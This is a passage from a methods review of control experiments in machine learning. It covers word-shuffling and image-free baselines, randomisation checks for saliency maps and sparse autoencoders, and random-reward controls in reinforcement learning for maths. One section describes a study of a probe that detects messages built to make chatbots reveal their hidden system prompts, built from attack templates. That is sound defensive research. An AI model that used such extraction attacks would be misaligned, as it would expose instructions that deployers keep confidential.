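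In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) shuffled the words of one sentence per item at test time. They used tasks from GLUE, a collection of language benchmarks, and kept only items that the models had answered correctly, with equal numbers of each label. Accuracy therefore started at 100%, and guessing would give 50%. After shuffling, accuracy fell to 75.7% on RTE, a two-label inference task, and to between 83% and 89% on four other tasks. On CoLA, where the task is to spot ungrammatical sentences, it fell to 50.7%. CoLA is a positive control because it shows that the models could detect the scrambling when the task required it.

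Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, shuffled the words in both sentences of each pair at test time, 100 times per pair. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored 90.6% on ordinary MultiNLI pairs. For 98.7% of the pairs, at least one of the 100 scrambled versions got the right label. That figure means little, since even ten random guesses among three labels would include the right one 98% of the time. Where RoBERTa had been right about the original pair, it was right about 70.7% of the scrambled versions. Its overall accuracy on scrambled pairs was about 67%, well below 90.6% but still nearly twice the score from guessing.

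They also asked two experts to label 200 scrambled pairs, and the experts scored 58% and 38%. RoBERTa scored 100% on those pairs, but only because the researchers had chosen pairs it got right.

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, pretrained RoBERTa from scratch on books and Wikipedia with the words of every sentence shuffled, then fine-tuned it on normal text. Across the tasks scored by accuracy, scores fell by an average of only 3.3 points. On MultiNLI, accuracy fell from 86.1% with normal pretraining to 82.6%, while a network with no pretraining scored 65.7%. Pretraining on shuffled text therefore gave about five-sixths of the improvement on MultiNLI that normal pretraining gave.

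The models might have learned word order during fine-tuning instead, so the same team also scrambled the fine-tuning examples and tested on normal sentences. Models still exceeded 80% on MultiNLI, though scores on RTE fell more. In a grammar test without any fine-tuning, the normally pretrained model chose correctly between the singular and plural forms of a verb 91.2% of the time, compared with 59.0% for the model pretrained on shuffled text and 50% for guessing. Shuffling had badly damaged the model's grammar but barely lowered its scores on most of the benchmarks.

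### How word order leaked back in

Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, replied that the shuffled text still contained information about order. Models of this kind process all the words of a sentence at once and track their order through position embeddings, lists of numbers that mark the first place, the second place and so on. If word order in the training text were truly random, a model would gain nothing from learning that place 5 is next to place 6.

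Before these models read a text, a program splits its rarer words into pieces, so that "scrambling" might become "scramb" and "ling". The pretraining study shuffled the words before this split, so the pieces of each word stayed together and in order. From them the model could learn that neighbouring positions belong together, and it could then apply this to ordinary sentences during fine-tuning.

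Scrambling a short sentence can also leave some of its word order intact. Four words can be rearranged in nine ways so that none stays in its place, and five of these keep at least two neighbouring words together in their original order.

A third leak remains even when the experimenter shuffles the pieces after the split. Some words, such as "thank", occur mostly in short sentences, so a word carries some information about how far away the end of the sentence is. As a control, Ravishankar and colleagues trained a small model on words drawn at random from the whole collection, and its position embeddings showed no pattern. When they drew the words for short and long sentences from different lists, a pattern appeared.

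They also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal representations to predict which of two words came first in a sentence. Its accuracy was up to 72% for the model pretrained on shuffled text, about 81% for the normal model and about 50% for a model without position embeddings. This is weaker evidence than the position patterns, because the sentences were in normal order and the classifier may partly be relying on the position embeddings themselves, regardless of what the model learned from its training text. A network with position embeddings but random weights would have been a better comparison.

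The leak is real, but its size is uncertain. Ravishankar and colleagues compared shuffling before and after the split only in small models that they did not fine-tune, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the 82.6% on MultiNLI depended on the leak.

Their other objection is to the benchmarks. To understand "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", the reader has to know who explained the theory, which the words don't show without their order. On a set of such sentences, pretraining on shuffled text reduced accuracy from 73.5% to 62.9%. On the harder tasks where order mattered, the average drop was 8.1 points.

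### What an unchanged or lower score means

If a model's score stays the same after the experimenter removes some structure from the input, the model can pass the benchmark without that structure, provided it is really gone, which Ravishankar and colleagues disputed. An unchanged score does not show that the model ignores the structure when it is present. Srikanth and Rudinger's models used the premise when they had it, even though they could have got many items right without it.

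If a model scores lower on scrambled or partial input, it may have needed the structure that was removed, or it may simply never have seen such input. A pretraining study by Sinha and colleagues gives reason to take the second explanation seriously. On three tasks, including RTE, fine-tuning on scrambled text hurt a normally pretrained model more than one pretrained on shuffled text. They suggest that the scrambled examples were too unlike anything the normal model had seen.

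*Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) gave the same written exam questions to LLaVA, a model that takes images and text, and Vicuna, the text-only model it was built on. LLaVA consistently did worse. Because none of the questions needed a picture, missing visual information can't explain its lower score.

Retraining on the reduced input largely solves this problem. A hypothesis-only classifier is trained without premises, so a missing premise at test time is nothing new to it. Its score reflects how well the label can be predicted from the hypothesis alone, whereas removing part of the input only at test time also measures how well one particular model handles incomplete input.

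### Visual questions without the picture

The models in the word-order dispute date from 2021 or earlier and are far smaller than current ones. Researchers now apply the same kind of control to models that answer questions about images, by leaving the image out.

*MIRAGE* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 on six benchmarks, three of them medical, with the images removed. The prompt did not mention that the image was missing, and the models often described one anyway and reasoned from it. For every model on every benchmark, accuracy without the image was greater than the further gain from adding it. However, accuracy without the image includes correct guesses. A model that guessed among four options would score 25%, and if it then scored 45% with the image, the gain would be only 20 points, so the same pattern would appear even if the questions contained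 no clues to the answers.

In *MMGist* (2026), models given only the text correctly answered 66.7% of the questions in AI2D, a test about diagrams, and 51.2% in MMMU, a test of expert knowledge. The paper attributes this partly to wording that leaves only one plausible answer and partly to general knowledge, much as Poliak and colleagues found with hypotheses.

Test designers can write questions that resist this. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models scored between 1% and 10% without the image. By Feng and colleagues' argument, these scores rule out an easy way for those models to answer from the text alone, but not a cue that combines the text with some trivial feature of the image.

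A model that has not trained on a benchmark may also miss patterns peculiar to it. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) therefore recommends going back to retraining. The designer cross-validates a classifier on the text of the test questions, without the images. This also scores how guessable each question is, so the designer can rewrite the worst ones before release.

Some new benchmarks include such controls from the start. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which introduces a Polish test of image understanding, runs models once without the image and once without the question. In the second condition, a model receives only the image and the answer options.

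None of this shows whether a model used the image when it had one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's responses with and without the image, but treats the result only as a proxy, because the output alone can't show what the answer was based on. A model may give the same correct answer in both cases for different reasons.

### Errors caught, errors missed and the price of a scramble

Partial-input baselines detect answers that leak through one part of the input, whether by word choice, grammar or length, but they miss cues that require two parts together. Leaving out the image can also reveal that a model memorised the test questions during pretraining, though the score alone isn't enough to tell memorisation from general knowledge or a cue that happens to point to the answer. Word shuffling detects benchmarks that a model can pass from vocabulary alone. It misses the effect of any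 word order that survives the shuffle, and it is a weak test for sentences whose words fit together in only one sensible way.

A hypothesis-only baseline takes one extra training run on shorter inputs, and a simple word-based classifier was enough to show that SNLI labels can often be predicted from the hypothesis alone. Leaving out images or shuffling at test time requires no training. Leaving out images takes one more pass through the test, while 100 shuffles per item take 100 passes. Shuffled pretraining takes far more compute. Each run in the study by Sinha and colleagues used 64 graphics processors for up to 72 hours, so three seeds took up to about 13,800 processor-hours for each way of scrambling the text.

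## Untrained networks as controls for explanation maps and sparse autoencoders

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Researchers can test whether a result depends on what a network has learned by replacing the trained weights with random ones, without changing the data. If the result stays the same, training can't be the cause.

One result that needs this control is the saliency map, a picture that colours the pixels said to drive a prediction. On a scan from the invented pneumonia classifier, colour on the infected part of the lung would be reassuring, and colour on the hospital's mark would be a warning. The simplest map is the gradient, ∂S/∂x, which measures how much the score S for a class would change if each pixel x changed slightly. Other methods build on it:

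- Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's brightness.
- Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of images running from blank to the real one, then multiplies by brightness.
- Guided backpropagation traces the score back through the network and discards negative values on the way.
- GradCAM works from the last convolutional layer and colours coarser regions.
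- Guided GradCAM multiplies a GradCAM map by a guided backpropagation map.

Nobody knows what the correct explanation map looks like for an ordinary photograph, so people may trust whichever method produces the most sensible-looking one.

### Two randomisation tests

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared saliency maps from trained networks with maps from two kinds of control network. For the first, they randomised a trained network's weights from the output layer down until no trained weights were left, which took 17 stages in Inception v3, a photo classifier. They also randomised single layers while keeping the other layers' trained weights. For the second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network did no better than guessing on test images, so its maps can't reflect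 a real link between image and label.

They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways: the rank correlation between pixel values, the same correlation with plus and minus signs ignored, structural similarity (which compares local patterns of light and dark), and a comparison of edge directions.

Gradient and GradCAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, so those methods passed the weight test. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. For example, guided backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps for a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays and for one with completely random weights.

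Gradient × input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible in their maps after several stages of randomisation, and the rank correlation with the original maps stayed high when computed on absolute values. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

Multiplying by the input can produce this pattern. Suppose a picture of a digit has 800 black pixels with value 0 and 200 white pixels with value 1, and multiplying it by two unrelated sets of random gradients gives two maps. The black pixels are 0 in both maps, so if signs are ignored, they tie for the lowest rank in both, and the rank correlation is about 0.98. If signs are kept, about half the white pixels rank above the black ones and half below, but which ones rank above is unrelated between the maps, so the correlation is about 0.

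### Objections to the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that the outcome of the weight test depends on the images. They built pictures containing several objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. A good map should colour only the object that determines the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both did this, and both gave visibly different maps for an untrained network, so the test gives no reason to prefer either method on these pictures. A likely explanation is that a photograph of a single bird can't show whether a map traces edges regardless of the network or shows what the network uses, because a good classifier should also use the bird's edges.

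The order of randomisation also affects the result. Randomising layers from the output down leaves the early layers intact until the end, so maps made halfway through should still somewhat resemble the original. The test would therefore underrate a method that draws heavily on early layers. But this doesn't explain guided backpropagation's failure on Adebayo and colleagues' images, where the maps hardly changed even when every layer was random.

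The similarity measures are a bigger problem. A program that ignored the network and returned fresh random noise each time would pass, since two noise maps have a correlation near zero. Ranking explanation methods by how far similarity falls therefore favours noisy maps over smooth ones. The ranking also depends on the measure. Structural similarity on Inception v3 grouped GradCAM at the top with guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, although Adebayo and colleagues count GradCAM as passing and the other two as failing.

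Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which introduces an image classifier with built-in maps, reports rank correlations without signs after randomising layers. It presents the low similarity as evidence that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. But the test shows only that the map depends on the weights somehow, and such a map could still highlight the wrong regions.

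These objections cast more doubt on the passes than on the failures. If a map stays the same when the entire network is replaced, it is useless for debugging that network, at least on images of that kind. The tests don't support ranking the methods that pass.

### Probes and control tasks

Researchers also train probes on a network's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. If a probe can predict from a language model's activations whether a word is a noun or a verb, the model may represent parts of speech, or the probe may have memorised during its own training that "dog" is usually a noun.

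A control task measures how much the probe can memorise. The experimenter gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps it fixed, so if "dog" draws label 7, it has label 7 in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help to predict these labels. The probe has to recognise the word and remember its label. The experimenter trains the same probe on the same activations, once for each task, and calculates

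selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Suppose a large probe scores 94% on parts of speech and 88% on the random labels, a selectivity of 6 points. A smaller probe scores 92% and 61%, a selectivity of 31 points. The smaller probe scores two points lower on parts of speech, but its score is much better evidence about the language model because memorising words explains less of it. Neither probe's results show that the model uses part-of-speech information when it generates text.

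Each word must keep the same label every time it appears. If the experimenter shuffled labels separately for each occurrence, even a probe that memorised words would score at chance on new sentences. The same happens to a classifier that recognises patients when the team shuffles labels scan by scan.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Model's Tell*, used the occurrence-by-occurrence version. Their probe detects messages designed to make a chatbot reveal its hidden instructions. They append a sentence such as "Based on the above, I will give my system prompt" to the user's message. The probe's input is the probability the language model assigns to each word of that sentence, not the model's internal activations. Across eleven models, the AUROC was at least 0.94 with the real labels and between 0.50 and 0.53 after they shuffled the labels and retrained the probe. They reported the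 larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC, so no value could fall below 0.50.

They conclude that the probes don't memorise particular samples. However, they built the attacks from 83 templates, and each template appears in many samples, always with the label "attack". After this kind of shuffle, a probe that only recognised templates would also have fallen to chance. A control task would give each template and each harmless question one fixed random label. Their tests on templates and hidden instructions that the probe had never seen are better evidence against memorisation, because the AUROC was still at least 0.94.

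Zhang and colleagues also replaced the appended sentence with "Let's plan a fun weekend trip together." With this sentence, the AUROC for nine models ranged from 0.64 to 0.83 on unseen attacks and instructions. The meaning of the sentence matters, but much of the signal remains when the sentence is unrelated to leaking instructions.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

To use a probe, a researcher needs a concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is supposed to find the concepts by itself. A language model represents each token, a word or piece of a word, as a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers at each layer, and a single number often responds to several unrelated things. The SAE approximates this list, x, as a weighted sum of directions chosen from a much longer collection:

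x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

The SAE's encoder calculates the weights z, nearly all of which are zero for any given token. Its decoder stores the directions d. Each pair of a weight and a direction is a feature. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one concept, such as kindness or units of measurement.

There are too many features for people to label by hand, so researchers show a language model the passages where a feature is most active and ask it to describe the feature. They then test whether a model can use that description to predict where else the feature is active. Good predictions give a high interpretability score.

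Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. They scored the interpretability of 100 features from each SAE. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. In the smallest, the random networks scored lower, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores distinguish trained from random one-layer networks.

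A further control used the trained network but replaced the numbers representing each token with fresh noise at every occurrence. Interpretability scores fell to near chance. This shows that the scoring procedure doesn't rate everything highly, so the high scores for random networks need another explanation.

Features from trained and random networks do differ. One feature from a random network was active on "Stark" in the name of a symphony orchestra from Starkville, in a lighting company called Stark Raving Solutions and in the superhero Tony Stark. It was automatically described as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random networks they mostly kept responding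 to one or a few. Some features of the trained network were active on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions, but these can't be seen in the average score. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score doesn't prove that SAEs have found something in a trained model, not that SAEs find nothing there.

### Structure in an untrained network

A random network still has an architecture, and it still receives real inputs. Adebayo and colleagues show what architecture alone can do with a network of one layer. It slides a random filter, a 3 × 3 grid of weights, over a picture, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel is then

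the sum of a × w over the nine filter positions that cover the pixel,

where w is the filter weight at that position and a is 1 if the response there was positive and 0 otherwise. In an area of uniform brightness, all nine values of a are the same, so the gradient is the same throughout the area. At an edge, some are 1 and some are 0, and the gradient changes. A map from this network will tend to trace the edges in the picture although nobody has trained it to find any.

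With text, much of the structure comes from the input. A random network represents "Stark" by random numbers, but they are the same numbers every time. Most words are rare, so each word is already something like a rarely active feature. Heap and colleagues give a short argument for why random weights needn't destroy this. If the input is x = Dz, where z is a list of mostly inactive features and D holds their directions, then multiplying by random weights W gives

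Wx = (WD)z.

The directions have changed, but the list z has not, and an SAE could still recover it. Real networks also contain steps that aren't simple multiplication. In small simulations, passing data through a random two-layer network seemed to make the data sparser, even when they were pure noise. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve the sparse structure of language or add to it.

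### Different ways to randomise

Because an untrained network keeps some structure, the conclusion depends on exactly what the experimenter randomised.

| Randomisation | What stays the same | What a similar result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, as they were before training | Architecture and inputs | Training isn't needed for the result |
| All weights, matched to the trained mean and variance | Architecture, inputs and the typical size of the weights | The particular trained values aren't needed |
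| As above, but keeping the trained token representations | Also what the model learned about single tokens | What later layers learned isn't needed |
| One layer, or the layers nearest the output | All the other trained layers | The result doesn't depend on those layers |

Heap and colleagues used the first three. The matched random weights gave results closer to the trained model's than Pythia's original starting weights did, most clearly in the larger models. The researchers suspect weight size is the reason. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, so larger weights change the total more. Anyone who compares a trained network only with its starting weights may mistake a difference in weight size for something the network learned. Matching the mean and variance removes most of that difference, though it ignores any finer pattern in the weights.

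### Randomising the autoencoder instead

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but randomised part of the SAE, to test whether high scores require the SAE to learn its own features. Heap and colleagues instead tested whether high scores require a trained language model.

As a positive control, they first made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of SAE to find those directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions and the fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can evidently reconstruct activations fairly well without finding the features that produced them.

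They then trained SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B, an open language model from Google, and compared them with three baselines. The first had fixed random decoder directions. The second had a fixed random encoder, so training changed only the activation thresholds and the decoder. The third, called "soft-frozen", let the decoder directions move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

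The table gives results for one type of SAE with about 160 active features. The probing column shows how accurately the single best feature predicts a concept such as sentiment (guessing scores 0.50). The editing column shows how well changing features alters one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without disturbing others.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
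| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

On interpretability, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs and that current measures can't certify that features are meaningful. Their conclusion about the measures is sound, but "match" is too strong, because no single baseline does as well as the trained SAE on everything. The best probing score comes from one baseline and the best editing score from another. Across two language models and three seeds, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three seeds, a nonsignificant difference isn't good evidence that the two perform equally.

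The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can be 0.8 parts old direction and 0.6 parts new, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The new part can point anywhere perpendicular to the old direction, so the result can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a real feature, compared with about 0.02 typical of two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a real feature has almost no chance of having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any starting direction, but this doesn't exclude a partial match of 0.6 after training.

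With a stricter limit of 0.95, which reduces the new part to 0.31, probing fell to 0.637 and editing to 0.681, still not far below the trained SAE. The two baselines with fully fixed parts are cleaner controls, and their editing scores are clearly lower. Their probing scores remain fairly high, partly because the language model itself was trained. Its activations already contain information about sentiment, and a few of the tens of thousands of random features will pick some of it up.

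### What the controls miss and what they cost

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one shows which results come from the architecture, the input or the scoring procedure, but not whether the trained network has learned the wrong thing. If the pneumonia classifier relies on hospital marks, its maps and features will still differ from a random network's, just as a sound classifier's would. Control tasks identify probes that memorise words, but a selective probe can still find information that the network never uses.

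Randomising weights to test a saliency method requires no training. Randomising Inception v3 in 17 stages requires 17 extra maps per image, while the test with shuffled labels requires one extra training run. A control task requires training one more probe, which is usually small. SAE controls take more compute because each random network needs its own SAE for every layer studied. Each SAE took Korznikov and colleagues about 12 hours on one graphics processor, so running their three baselines with three seeds on one layer would take about 108 processor-hours.

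## Re-run baselines and random rewards in mathematical training of language models

Using random weights tests whether a result depends on training at all. A narrower control keeps the training but randomises the rewards. If a method works because it rewards right answers, it should stop working under this control. In 2025 researchers ran the control on a popular method of teaching language models mathematics, and in one model about three-quarters of the improvement remained.

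The method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several answers to a problem, and a program compares each final answer with the known solution, giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm for this, the direction and strength of the push on answer i depend on its advantage,

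Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r),

where r stands for the rewards of all the answers to the same problem. If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

### Rewards by coin toss

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, with five kinds of reward. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, where it scored 49.4% before this training.

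| What earned a reward | Gain in points | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 | 78.5% |
| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 | 76.5% |
| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 | 73.5% |
| A coin toss | 21.4 | 70.8% |
| Any answer in the box that the prompt asked for | 13.8 | 63.2% |

Assigning rewards by coin toss is the cleanest control. Rewarding wrong answers still gives the model some information, because it has to finish its reasoning and state an answer in a readable form, and many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones.

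When random rewards go mostly to right answers, most of the penalised answers are right too, and the two effects cancel. A high share of right answers therefore doesn't explain why random rewards work. Shao and colleagues also ran a sanity check in which no answer ever earned a reward, and the score did not change, as expected.

In the Llama and OLMo2 model families, by contrast, random and wrong-answer rewards mostly left scores flat or lowered them. True rewards did improve OLMo2's scores, a positive control showing that the training could work on that model when the rewards were informative.

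These results undermine many papers that tested a new reward only on Qwen. Random rewards raise the score by 21 points, so a new reward that raises it by 24 is only 3 points better than chance. Shao and colleagues reran two published methods on ten models. One rewards the model for agreeing with its own majority answer, and the other trains on a single problem. Both worked on Qwen models and often failed on the others.

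### Habits from pretraining

Shao and colleagues argue that the training brought out a habit the model already had. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65.0% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. It got 60.9% of these answers right, compared with 28.0% of the others. (One table in the paper gives 35.0% for the others, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score of 49.4%.) With random rewards, the share of answers containing code rose as high as 95.6%.

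The code might have been a side effect rather than a cause of the gains, so the researchers tested this by encouraging and discouraging it. When they made the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose to 64.4%. When they withheld rewards from answers containing code, the gain from format rewards disappeared, but the gain on MATH-500 from rewarding wrong answers remained, so code is only part of the explanation.

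Clipping, a safeguard in GRPO, is the suspected reason that random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits. The algorithm stops raising a token's probability once it has risen by a set proportion, typically 20%, and stops lowering it once it has fallen by the same proportion. Between these limits, the upward and downward pushes from random rewards cancel on average. Above the upper limit only downward pushes remain, and below the lower limit only upward ones. A token with a probability of 0.1 can cross either limit, at 0.12 or 0.08. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't cross its upper limit, which would be 1.08, so clipping can only bias its probability upward, which favours what the model already tends to write.

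When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, though performance in individual runs still rose or fell depending on the seed. They made clipping their main explanation in a revised version of their paper in February 2026.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used random rewards to test the training algorithms. Two algorithms without GRPO's clipping kept Qwen's score flat under random rewards and raised it under true ones. Under random rewards, GRPO raised the score with one seed and lowered it with another. On a toy problem with two equally good options, GRPO drifted towards the option that was more likely at the start, while a basic algorithm did not.

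Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found nearly the opposite. In their runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards often helped without clipping and sometimes hurt with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because under random rewards the ordinary signal points in random directions and largely cancels over many answers, while even a small bias adds up. Their runs are a more serious objection, but results vary too much between seeds for a handful of runs to settle the question.

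### Completing half-finished questions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen's training data included the MATH-500 test questions. They gave models the first 60% of each question and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the question word for word 54.6% of the time and correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete questions. For one question cut off after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B supplied the missing condition, that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then solved the problem.

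Mathematical questions are formulaic, so a model might be able to guess some endings. Wu and colleagues used two controls to check for this. Llama3.1-8B completed only 3.8% of the same questions, and Qwen completed none of the questions in LiveMathBench, which was released after the Qwen2.5 models. Endings are easier to guess when more of the question is shown, and even Llama completed 17.8% of MATH-500 when given 80% of each question. At 60%, few endings can be guessed, and it is hard to see how Qwen could have completed as many as it did without having trained on the questions.

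To test whether memorisation caused the gains from random rewards, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 5-step and 10-step ones. True rewards gave steady improvement, random rewards gave small and unstable gains at best, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. They conclude that the earlier gains came from contamination, meaning test questions in the training data, rather than from Qwen's mathematical strength.

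This conclusion goes too far. A long chain of fractions and cubes is very different from a competition problem. Writing code without running it may help the model set up a geometry question but not get the twelfth digit right. If so, random rewards would fail on the new problems even if this habit explained the whole gain on MATH-500. Fresh competition problems are a better comparison. On AIME 2025, a contest held after the models' training data ended, Shao and colleagues found that every reward other than the true one changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. This result favours memorisation, but the contest has only 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points. A more direct test would divide MATH-500 into questions that the model can complete and questions that it can't, and compare the gains from random rewards on each part.

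The two explanations also overlap. Wu and colleagues rely on clipping too, and differ from Shao and colleagues mainly on whether it strengthens a way of solving problems or a memorized answer. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B still solved familiar problems when they changed the numbers, which recall of answers can't explain. But the model stopped writing code when they rewrote the same problem with a different story. It may have trained on many close variants of the test questions, with solutions in code. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook by one of Shao's co-authors, takes a similar view, that random rewards should help only models with certain kinds of contamination.

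### Later evidence

Chen and colleagues propose a third explanation, that random rewards help models already strong on the task. The MATH-500 score of a Llama version trained on a stronger model's outputs rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of random rewards, although the run later collapsed. A smaller Qwen-Math model, which may also be contaminated, made no comparable gain.

Chen and colleagues argue mathematically that random rewards do less damage to a strong model. If c of G answers are right, the expected loss of useful signal is c(G − c)/G. With 16 answers, that is 4 when 8 are right and 1.75 when 14 are right. However, true rewards would have supplied the same amount of useful signal, so on average random rewards destroy all of it. The formula may explain why strong models are more stable under random rewards, but not why they improve. The Llama result also doesn't exclude memorisation,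 since Chen and colleagues note that the models behind this version show signs of contamination on MATH-500.

More recent work hasn't settled the disagreement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), a study of Qwen's internal layers, argues that spurious rewards activate the retrieval of stored answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used random rewards to train a version of OLMo-2, from one of the families that had not responded before, on strings of random tokens. When an instruction to solve a maths problem came before each string, accuracy on held-out questions rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best result, which was not typical. Training on the strings alone gave a sharply different result. The gain is hard to explain as retrieval of stored answers, because the strings could not have pointed to any particular problem, so the instruction must have brought out something more general.

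The review *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026) calls the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. That seems right. Qwen had almost certainly seen many of the test questions, but random rewards can also improve a model by other means, and how much of the 21.4 points comes from each is unknown. Models with documented training data should make this easier to investigate. *Olmo 3* (2025), for example, removed text matching its benchmarks from a late stage of its training data.

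### The score before training

In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu questioned an assumption behind this dispute, that the model really improved by 21.4 points. They compared the starting scores in seven reinforcement learning papers with official or standardised results for the same models. In most of the papers, the starting score was much too low.

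*Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven, reports a starting score of 49.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the standardised evaluation that Chandak and colleagues used gives 64.3%. Measured from the higher score, the gain from random rewards falls from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the gain from true rewards falls from 29.1 points to 14.2.

Another was the paper on training with a single problem, which reported that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500. Shao and colleagues measured almost the same starting score, 36.2%, with their usual prompt, but the untrained model scored 60.4% when they made it begin with the sentence about Python. Against that score, the gain would be about 13 points instead of 38. Forcing the opening sentence is less standard than the procedures Chandak and colleagues had in mind, but it involves no training.

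Subtracting one group's starting score from another group's final score is risky, because a better evaluation might have raised the trained model's score by 15 points as well, leaving the gain unchanged. Chandak and colleagues couldn't check this because, as far as they knew, the papers' trained models had not been released. Experiments by Wu and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence. The untrained Qwen models they tested did much worse when the question was placed inside the official chat template, a fixed wrapper of text that was not used in pretraining. Without the template, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B already scored about as well as the trained one, so much of the apparent gain was adaptation to the template.

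Meaningless prompts can also change the starting score. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by Shao's group, reports that using placeholder text as the prompt raised the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points, nearly as much as training with random rewards did.

This problem does not affect the comparison between random and true rewards, because both runs start from the same model. True rewards lead by 7.7 points whatever the starting score was.

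### How to rerun a baseline fairly

The baseline here is the untrained model, but the same procedure works for a rival method:

1. Run the baseline with its developers' own settings and compare the score with the one they published.
2. Once the two agree, run the baseline and the new method on the same data, with the same scoring code, limit on answer length and rules for choosing a prompt.
3. Give both the same tuning budget, and tune only on validation data.
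4. Score both on the test set at the end of training.
5. Save every answer, so that other people can rescore them.

The first step would have exposed the low Qwen score. With 500 questions, sampling error has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points for a model that scores 64%. A result of 49.4% is about seven standard deviations too low, which suggests a problem with the set-up rather than bad luck. This check only works if the published figure comes from the same test. Qwen's developers report 55.4%, but they used the full MATH test and gave the model four worked examples, so comparing against that figure would make 49.4% look less suspicious.

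Using the same prompt for the baseline and the trained model can be unfair. Training with a chat template teaches the model to handle that template, so a comparison that uses it favours the trained model. It is fairer to try the same list of prompts on both models and use validation data to choose the best prompt for each.

Unequal tuning can make a new method appear to beat an equally good rival. If luck alone makes scores vary with a standard deviation of two points, and the team reports the best of 40 versions of its own method, that version will score about 4.3 points above average. A rival tried only once gets no such advantage. Real tuning also finds better settings, which widens the gap further.

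### Equal tuning for optimizers and recommender systems

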